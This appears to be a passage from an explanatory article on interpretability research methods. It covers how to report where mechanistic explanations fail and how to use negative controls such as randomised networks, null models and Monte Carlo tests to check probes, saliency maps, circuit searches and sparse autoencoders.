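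Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices, except in a simple case with one-by-one matrices. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution to the hidden layer, accuracy fell to 0%, but when they reversed both, it stayed at 100%, as the coset explanation predicts. They described the networks as completely reverse engineered.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both groups had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices from the first explanation shuffle these vectors among themselves. For the most common representation, there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each hidden neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors. The neuron's weights come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and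 are the same for all rearrangements that send a vector to the same place. These rearrangements form a coset. Both earlier observations were correct, but neither explained how the neurons work together.

The structure also explains the uneven preference between representations. The common representation needs at least five vectors and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues could have left out this anomaly, but they reported it, and it became evidence for a better explanation.

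To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into guarantees of accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, calculate a lower bound on the margin by which the idealised network ranks the right answer above every other.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin exceeds this bound. On these, the real network must also be right.

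The researchers calculated how much accuracy each explanation guaranteed for 100 networks, whose true accuracy averaged 100%. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for all of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, but nothing for roughly half. Checking the new explanation took about a third as long as running every input.

Wu and colleagues found two common types of these failures. Some networks lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same for every pair varied. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. All 100 networks had both earlier properties, so checking for them would not have revealed this gap in understanding.

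A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because researchers make choices when they turn an informal explanation into a proof, and some of those choices may be too pessimistic. Passing an intervention test can also be weak evidence for one. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the results went in the same direction.

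If the earlier papers had claimed only what their evidence covered, readers could have seen them as two compatible partial findings. Reporting what a partial mechanism leaves unexplained doesn't diminish the finding, and it stops readers from treating the mechanism as complete.

### Studies that published their own limits

Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, produces the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it knows the answer's text. They identified attention heads that promote the correct letter and found that a much simplified version of these heads worked equally well on ordinary questions. The heads seemed partly to track an option's position in the list, such as second or third.

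They then replaced the usual answer labels A, B, C and D with random ones. On this wider set of questions, their explanation based on position in the list accounted for only part of what the heads did, and they reported this in the abstract. If they had tested only the usual labels, the explanation would have looked more complete than it was.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help to predict what a model will do. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and all four authors had helped to develop at least one of the tools. They built their test as follows:

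1. Sample 30 responses to each prompt, most of them from real conversations, and have a language model flag unexpected behaviour.
2. Have an agent edit the prompt, sample another 30 responses and measure how often the behaviour now occurs.
3. Turn each edit into a claim that it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15.
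4. Show a predictor, which is another language model, the original conversation and the claim, and ask how likely the claim is to be true.

Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

Some predictors could also use a tool up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about Gemma's activations, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes them in words, and an SAE lists active features with their labels. The score below (AUROC) is the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test used 1,294 claims about Gemma.

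| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. The tools changed Opus's answers, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims that Karvonen and colleagues examined.

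The paper describes individual failures as well as successes. In one failure, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had not mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA produced descriptions about famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Karvonen and colleagues also publish 20 randomly selected investigations next to four they chose by hand, so readers can compare typical cases with the best ones.

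All three types of tool had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. In those tests, the tools often revealed a concept that wasn't in the prompt. With natural behaviours, the cause was usually in the prompt, and the difficulty was telling which part mattered. The earlier successes are still evidence that the tools can help, but they don't establish that the tools explain natural behaviours.

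This negative result covers only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can change, and the test excludes tools that intervene on the model. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic often uses such tools on more complex behaviours, for case studies in the safety reports it publishes with its models. Most of these case studies do not compare the tool with reading the transcript. The post recommends treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only "suggestive evidence".

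### When the tool is at fault

A failure to explain a behaviour may come from the tool or how it was used, and so reveal little about the network. Karvonen and colleagues cannot tell whether the activations lack the causal information, the tools fail to extract it, or the predictors used the tools badly. They tried different settings and had another model work on improving the prompts overnight, but neither helped.

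A reported failure can also be mistaken. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a method for intervening on selected directions in a network's activations can produce illusory explanations. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the 2023 paper's definition of an illusion. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the method.

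These are reasons to describe failures carefully, but they don't justify omitting them. "This method did not explain these inputs" is accurate whether the fault lies in the method or the proposed mechanism, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the explanation needs to know about the failure. Dropping every suspected tool failure from the count would also let authors discard inconvenient cases without proving that the tool was at fault.

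### Endless lists and early exploration

A failure report only has to cover the inputs to which the claim applies. Researchers can draw a random sample of those inputs, count the failures and describe some of them. They don't have to list everything a language model does that remains unexplained, which would be impossible.

Measuring how often a method succeeds can take a lot of work when a person has to study each case, as with attribution graphs, but even a small random sample would be useful. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that about 25% of their graphs gave satisfying insight. If the true share is close to that, 30 randomly chosen prompts would usually be enough to estimate it to within about 15 percentage points.

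A stronger objection is that early research needs freedom. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop standards for auditing, but they agree that a new field benefits from starting out flexible. Stander and colleagues noticed the coset pattern by spending time looking at weights and activations, a step that no fixed procedure would have included. They then checked the pattern on 228 networks.

Failure reporting would constrain researchers only in the second stage, when they claim that a pattern holds generally. In an exploratory paper, they can write "we saw this in three prompts that we chose because they looked interesting" and leave measuring how often it happens for later.

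### A model failure report

Suppose a researcher claims that ten attention heads make a language model choose between "is" and "are" to match the subject of the sentence. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first defines the population as all 52,000 sentences in a collection of English news articles where the next word is "is" or "are", then draws 400 at random. Before running the circuit, the researcher defines success as the circuit recovering between 80% and 120% of the full model's logit difference between the two verbs. The researcher keeps sentences where the full model picks the wrong verb, because the circuit is supposed to explain the model's errors too.

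The circuit succeeds on 312 of the 400 sentences, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 82%. The researcher then reads the 88 failures and groups them by sentence type. The table also shows how many sentences of each type were in the sample, since a type can produce many failures just because it is common.

| Type of sentence | In the sample | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
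| Another noun comes between subject and verb and differs in number ("The keys to the cabinet are") | 70 | 41 | 59% |
| Two subjects joined by "and" | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Collective noun ("The team is") | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| All other sentences | 278 | 14 | 5% |

Ten of the 88 failures, chosen at random, appear in full in an appendix.

The researcher repeats the test with a different kind of ablation to see whether the original method caused the failures. The repeat covers all 400 sentences, because retesting only the failures could raise the success rate but not lower it. Eleven failures become successes and seven successes become failures. The success rate rises by only one percentage point, but those 18 results depend on the method, so the researcher marks them in the report.

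Restricting the claim to "all other sentences" would give a 95% success rate, but that figure is probably too high because the researcher chose the sentence types after seeing the failures. The researcher therefore fixes the definitions and draws 400 new sentences. Of these, 265 fall under "all other sentences", and the circuit fails on 17 of them, or 6.4%.

The final claim is that the ten heads account for the choice between "is" and "are" in about 94% of news sentences that have no collective noun, joined subject or intervening noun of different number. These sentences make up about two-thirds of the population. The report does not explain the 17 new failures, and it lists other verbs, questions, fiction and other languages as untested.

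## What a negative control is

A negative control tests whether a method would produce an equally convincing explanation of a network without the mechanism being studied. The researcher runs the whole method on a case built to lack that mechanism, where a sound method should find nothing. A failure report cannot test this, because it only shows where an explanation breaks down.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a well-known 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in the fish's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. A dead fish can't react to photographs, so the analysis had to be at fault. It did not correct for the number of places it tested.

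### Controls and other comparisons

Scientists use the term "negative control" loosely. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives examples of researchers applying it to groups that receive no treatment, groups that receive the usual treatment, and separate populations that should not respond. The paper defines a control by the result the researcher assumes in advance. For a null control, which corresponds to a negative control, the assumed result is zero.

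One of their examples is an experiment on how the caffeine in coffee affects blood pressure. Decaffeinated coffee is the comparison that isolates caffeine, but it could raise blood pressure too. Sitting quietly without a drink is a null control, because blood pressure should stay the same. If it rises, something else is affecting the measurements, such as a waiting-room television showing election results.

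Several comparisons in interpretability papers resemble negative controls. One is the chance baseline, the score that guessing would achieve, such as 50% for a probe with two equally common labels. Researchers can calculate it without running the method, so it doesn't show how well the method scores when the mechanism is absent. Suppose a probe reaches 80% on a trained network and 72% on a negative control, the same architecture with random weights. The probe's score on the trained network is 30 points above chance but only eight above the control.

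Comparing two methods shows which scores higher, but both may be picking up the same artefact. An ablation alters the network, but it tests an explanation the researcher already has. For example, ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 small tests whether those heads matter. Taking the search that found them and running it on a scrambled copy of GPT-2 small would test whether the search produces plausible circuits even in a scrambled network.

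A method that never reported anything would pass every negative control, so researchers also need positive controls, which are cases where they know the mechanism is present because somebody put it there.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes a 1 at every "x", and the next attention layer averages these numbers over the positions so far. The network also contains an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing. A good circuit-finding method should return only the two working layers.

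Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because every variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original. It seemed to encode each token's target position differently. Researchers could therefore no longer rely on the original program to check explanations of how the compressed network worked.

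Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Training works as follows:

1. Assign each step of the known program to a component of the new network.
2. Run the program and the network on one input, but give one step, and the component assigned to it, the values they would have on a second input. Penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
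3. Choose a component with no assigned step and replace its activation with its value on another input. Penalise the network if its answer is no longer correct.
4. Train the network on ordinary inputs as well, so that it also solves the task without interventions.

Gupta and colleagues added the third step to an existing procedure. They found that without it, components outside the planted circuit still affected the output. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on 100% of the validation data.

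They then used these 16 networks to compare five circuit-finding methods. They scored each method by AUROC on how well it told edges in the circuit from edges outside it, so a method could not do well by including every edge. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), intervenes on edges to see which ones matter. It clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison had not found a clear difference between the two, but it covered few tasks and relied on circuits found by hand, which may be wrong.

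Another gradient-based method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but finding no significant difference across 16 networks is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

The comparison may also have been unfair to some gradient-based methods. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the training to 100%, and Gupta and colleagues suggest the small gradients as a reason subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching did worse. A method that failed because of a peculiarity of the test networks might still be faithful on large ones, although Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not be. Passing is also limited evidence, since each network is tiny and performs one task. Lindner and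 colleagues describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

### Null models

Researchers can edit any part of a network, so they can choose precisely what a negative control lacks. The options below include several from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) and from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the residual stream, and a block is an attention layer and its MLP layer.

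| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | The architecture and a consistent embedding for each token | Everything learned, including the scale of the weights | Does the result require training? |
| Random weights with matched mean and variance | The same, plus the average and spread of each trained weight matrix | The learned pattern of weights | Does it require learned structure, or only weights of the right size? |
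| Random blocks with trained embeddings | What the network learned about individual tokens | What the attention and MLP layers learned | Do the trained layers contribute anything? |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances and angles between activations | Their alignment with individual neurons | Are the neurons special, or would any directions do? |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | The trained layers | Any consistent link between a token and its embedding | Does the result depend on which tokens the text contains? |
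| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | The link between activations and labels | Could the probe have scored as well on meaningless labels? |
| Random circuits of equal size | The network, the task and the number of components | The choice of components | Would an arbitrary circuit do as well? |
| Partly trained checkpoints | What the network had learned by that point | What it learned later | Did the mechanism appear after that point? |

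A null model that suits one method can be useless for another. Rotating the activations does not change the accuracy an ordinary linear probe can reach, because the probe can learn rotated weights to match. The trained network could therefore never score higher than this null. But rotation is a demanding test for claims about single neurons. BERT's neurons failed it because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

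The null model should also be as large as the network under study. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that searches activations for directions that behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. The search achieved nothing on small random networks, but with an oversized hidden layer it found enough random structure to manipulate the network's answers. Testing only a small null model would therefore have understated the risk of false positives.

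### The Monte Carlo test

One run on one null model gives only a rough comparison, since another set of random weights might have scored higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that uses many:

1. Choose a null model and a score, such as probe accuracy.
2. Run the full method on the trained network and record the observed score.
3. Generate B null models at random, run the full method on each and record their scores.
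4. Calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reaches 81% accuracy on the trained network, and its accuracy on 20 null models ranges from 69% to 78%. None of the null scores reaches 81%, so p = (1 + 0)/(20 + 1), or about 0.048, just below the 0.05 threshold. If one null model had reached 82%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would not have been significant.

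With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. An accuracy of 99% on the trained network would give the same p-value as 81%, so the researcher should also report the size of the gap. Using 100 null models would lower that minimum to 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The formula adds one to both counts to include the trained network's own score. If the null hypothesis is true, that score comes from the same distribution as the 20 null scores. Each of the 21 scores is then equally likely to be the highest (ignoring ties), so the trained network has the highest score with probability 1/21. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the same point about permutation tests, where adding one amounts to including the original data among the random draws.

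Without the correction, the p-value in the example would be 0/20, or zero, but 20 draws cannot prove that a higher null score is impossible. The false positive rate would also be too high. Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive a formula for this rate in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected test declares a result significant if at most one null score reaches the observed one, since 1/20 is exactly 0.05. Under the null hypothesis, the trained network ranks first or second with probability 2/21, so the false positive rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. Phipson and Smyth wrote about genetics, where the problem grows with the number of tests. With 1,000 random draws for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would receive a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect.

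The test works only if researchers apply the full method to the null models. If they try several layers of the trained network and report the best one, they must do the same for every null model. Otherwise the trained network has more chances to score well.

This can take a lot of compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test doesn't require retraining the language model and that some null models need at most one run of the network. The test therefore takes little compute for probes, but a claim about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) requires training a new SAE for every null model. Heap and colleagues trained each SAE in their main experiments on 100 million tokens, and 20 null models would require 20 such SAEs for a single layer.

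Some scores are also meaningless for a null model. One common SAE score measures how much of its performance a language model keeps when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. Heap and colleagues note that this score makes sense only for the trained network, because a random one predicts text very badly with either set of activations.

Circuit searches have a similar problem, because a random network has no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery" therefore takes the target behaviour from the trained network. Its null model is a "reset network", in which the researchers shuffled parts of the attention weights and the constants in the MLP layers. The reset network keeps the average size of the activations at each layer but can no longer do the task. The researchers then run the search algorithm on the reset network to look for a circuit that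 reproduces the trained network's outputs. If the algorithm finds one, it will probably also include components that don't belong in the circuit on ordinary networks.

### Choosing what to destroy

A low p-value shows only that the trained network differs from the chosen null model. If the null destroys too much structure, almost any structure in the trained network will be enough to beat it. For example, Heap and colleagues replaced the token embeddings with fresh random noise at every position, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated embeddings. They expected auto-interpretability scores to fall to chance. Beating this null would show that the SAE's features are related to the text, which few people would doubt.

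A network with random weights is a stricter control, because its activations still carry token identity. Its embeddings are random, but the word "terrible" gets the same one every time. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a trace of that embedding usually remains at the last layer. In hundreds of dimensions, random embeddings point in very different directions, so a simple classifier can tell them apart. A sentiment probe on a random network can therefore learn that reviews containing "terrible" tend to be negative, and an SAE can learn a feature that is active only on that word.

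Such results are not necessarily errors. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network arguably performs a basic computation by preserving the structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that computation faithfully. Because the random network does encode which word is present, it is a negative control for the claim that training produced the feature, but not for the claim that the network encodes the word.

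The opposite mistake is to use a null model that keeps the mechanism. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested whether Claude could work out what small networks do from their weights. The negative controls were untrained networks, and the prompt always offered "untrained / random weights" as a possible answer. The researchers also took trained networks and reordered their hidden units, moving each unit's connections with it, which made the weights look different but left the function unchanged. This was a consistency check, because a faithful reading should stay the same. Anyone who used the reordered networks as null models would conclude that the method finds nothing, because both sides of the comparison would contain the real mechanism.

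Null models often keep only part of a mechanism, which is harder to notice. Suppose a language model has learned where cities are and stores most of this knowledge in its token embeddings. A null model that randomizes the blocks but keeps the trained embeddings would retain most of that knowledge, so the trained network would barely outperform it. This would show that the trained layers add little to what the embeddings already contain, not that the model has learned no geography.

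Using two null models can prevent both mistakes. In this invented example, a probe predicts whether a city lies north or south of the equator, and half the cities lie on each side:

| Network | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | 61% | 61% |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | 84% | 63% |
| Trained network | 86% | 86% |

The trained network beats the fully random one by 25 points in both results, so we can't distinguish them using that null model alone. Comparing with the second null model shows that most of the gain from training is already available in the embeddings in Result 1, while the trained layers account for most of it in Result 2.

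Even then, the trained layers could account for the higher score in two ways. They may compute something new, or they may only preserve information that was already clear in the embeddings. Random layers can blur such information, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found with the locations of places. Running the probe on the embeddings, before any layer, would help to separate these possibilities.

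Epidemiologists face similar problems when they use negative controls to look for bias. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, advises researchers to define the sources and expected direction of the bias beforehand. *Negative controls* warns that a control can miss the bias it is meant to detect or react to a different one, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and produce a reassuring result. In interpretability, a method might find nothing in a random network only because it works poorly on that network's unusual activations. A researcher could check this by adding a simple artificial signal to those activations and seeing whether the method detects it.

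Eftekharizadeh specifies two null models for testing whether a direction in a network's activations represents a particular cue in the prompt. Both use the same estimation and intervention steps as the real direction, and the analysis compares the real direction's effect with each null separately. One null shuffles the labels on the training examples before estimating the direction. Eftekharizadeh states what each null matches and what it does not, including a structural difference that shuffling does not control for.

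## Interpretability methods run on randomised models

An influential early test of explanation methods on random weights used image classifiers. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "bird", researchers often use a saliency map, which shades each pixel by how much it matters to the answer. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the score for "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. If a classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, x₁ and x₂, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different explanation.

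Researchers had developed many refinements of gradient saliency maps, often because the refined maps looked better. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the network. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the other, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

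A method that fails the first test can't help find faults in a network, because its maps would look the same whatever the network had learned. If a method fails the second test, it can't explain how images relate to labels. For example, a map of a CT scan doesn't explain the diagnosis if it stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp outlines. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a network or training data.

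For two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. The maps also still ranked the pixels similarly to the originals when the comparison left out whether a pixel counted for or against the label. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, which someone judging by eye would have missed.

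*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the randomisation test also depends on the images. The researchers built images containing more than one object and trained networks to classify different ones, such as a shape for one network and a digit in the same picture for another. With these images, ordinary and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that the network needed, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. The images may matter because a typical photograph has a single main object, so a map can change little when the network is randomised.

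Despite this criticism, guided backpropagation remains doubtful on ordinary photographs, because its maps still didn't change there. But a method that fails the test on one set of inputs may still work on others. A randomisation test works best on inputs where a network with the mechanism and one without it should produce clearly different explanations.

### Probes on random language models

Probes raise a similar problem, because much of what they detect is already in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments that each use the Monte Carlo test to compare a trained model with 100 randomised copies.

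The first experiment used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the probes on the randomised models at any layer. At a threshold of 0.05, this means that for each layer, at least five of the 100 randomised models did as well as the trained one.

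BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The random models' accuracy could also come from words such as "terrible", which their activations still encode. But the experiment shows that a researcher could have reported a "sentiment representation" at every layer, with accuracy far above chance, when an untrained network would have given much the same numbers.

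The second experiment used probes to identify the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. BERT's middle layers beat the randomised models, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label. The other layers did not beat the randomised models. They contain part-of-speech information, but so do the random networks, because a word's identity usually indicates its part of speech.

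The third experiment shows where the inherited information comes from. It used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models that EleutherAI released for research. The probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from its name. This time the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks. They measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts.

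The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. Trained layers gave a slightly higher R² than random ones. By the end, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the average randomised model, mainly because the randomised models differed so little from each other. Training did teach the layers something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would have overstated how much, because a lot of the information was already in the embeddings.

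### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs are trained without labels, which might make them less vulnerable. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of four null models: the model before training, a model with random weights that match the mean and variance of the trained weights, the same randomised model with the trained embeddings kept, and a noise control that replaces the token embeddings with noise.

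Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. They were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features at each token (here, k = 32) and set the rest to zero.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature. It then received passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the feature activated on those tokens. The score was the AUROC of these judgements.

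In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. On measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, the random models were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Random weights matched in size to the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did, perhaps because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

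Heap and colleagues checked several ways their set-up might have caused the result. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changing their width made little difference. They also trained deliberately poor SAEs, with very few features and only four active at a time, on the one-billion-parameter model. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their features received similar auto-interpretability scores. The score therefore did little to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, or trained networks from random ones.

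The features themselves differed between the randomised and trained models. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, simulation equipment or Asics shoes. In a model with matched random weights, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model's description of this feature, as nouns for people or things with authority, has little support in the passages. In the trained model, for example, a layer 8 feature was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about local economies.

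To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated each feature's token entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, over the passages that activate it most. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

In the trained model, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The control's features were active on many unrelated tokens, and no description could predict when they would be active.

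Entropy is more useful alongside the auto-interpretability score. In the random models, features that were active on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens but still matched their descriptions. An average score over 100 features does not show whether a model has such features, because a feature for "Stark" can raise the average as much as a feature for economic development.

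### Cases where training made a clear difference

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found a much larger gap between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones.

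The first result is compatible with the Pythia experiments, where the smallest models also showed the largest gap. It is less clear why the gap narrows as models get larger. Larger models have larger SAEs, and Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific when there are more of them, which makes descriptions easier to apply. If so, a high score in a large model may partly reflect the width of the SAE.

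Many concepts in ordinary text have their own word, and most words are rare, so a network that merely preserves the words already has sparse, meaningful features. By contrast, a chess concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand, so no single token in a list of moves identifies it. To represent a fork, a network has to compute the board position, which a random network has not learned to do.

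The chess study could also score features against concepts that require some computation, whereas a feature that detects a single word gets full credit in auto-interpretability scoring. The results may therefore conflict because the researchers defined success differently, as well as because the networks differ.

### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. If training discovers the right features, fixing either part at random values should make the SAE perform much worse.

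They built three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout, and only the encoder learns. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

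Korznikov and colleagues got the idea for the third baseline from watching an SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had hardly moved. They suspected that SAEs reach good scores through small adjustments to random directions.

They trained the SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B and compared them on four measures. The first was explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU. The second was interpretability. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and then, for each one, had to identify which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did. The third was sparse probing, which picks the single feature that best matches a concept, such as positive sentiment, and tests how accurately it predicts that concept.

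The fourth measure, causal editing, swaps features between inputs. In "Paris is in France", for example, researchers replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then says that Paris is in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French.

The paper's headline comparison favours the baselines. They scored 0.87 or 0.88 for interpretability (the paper gives both figures) against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these figures come from different baselines, as the full results for layer 12 of Gemma show. They are for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs:

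| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen decoder equalled it on editing but did worse on probing, and the frozen decoder did the reverse. The soft-frozen decoder also closely matched the trained SAE on interpretability, while only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 with a frozen encoder.

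Across both models and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature probing and 20 of 30 of editing. Three runs per SAE are too few to detect small differences, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs perform equally well. "Matched" is therefore too strong, but the gaps are surprisingly small for SAEs with half of their structure fixed at random.

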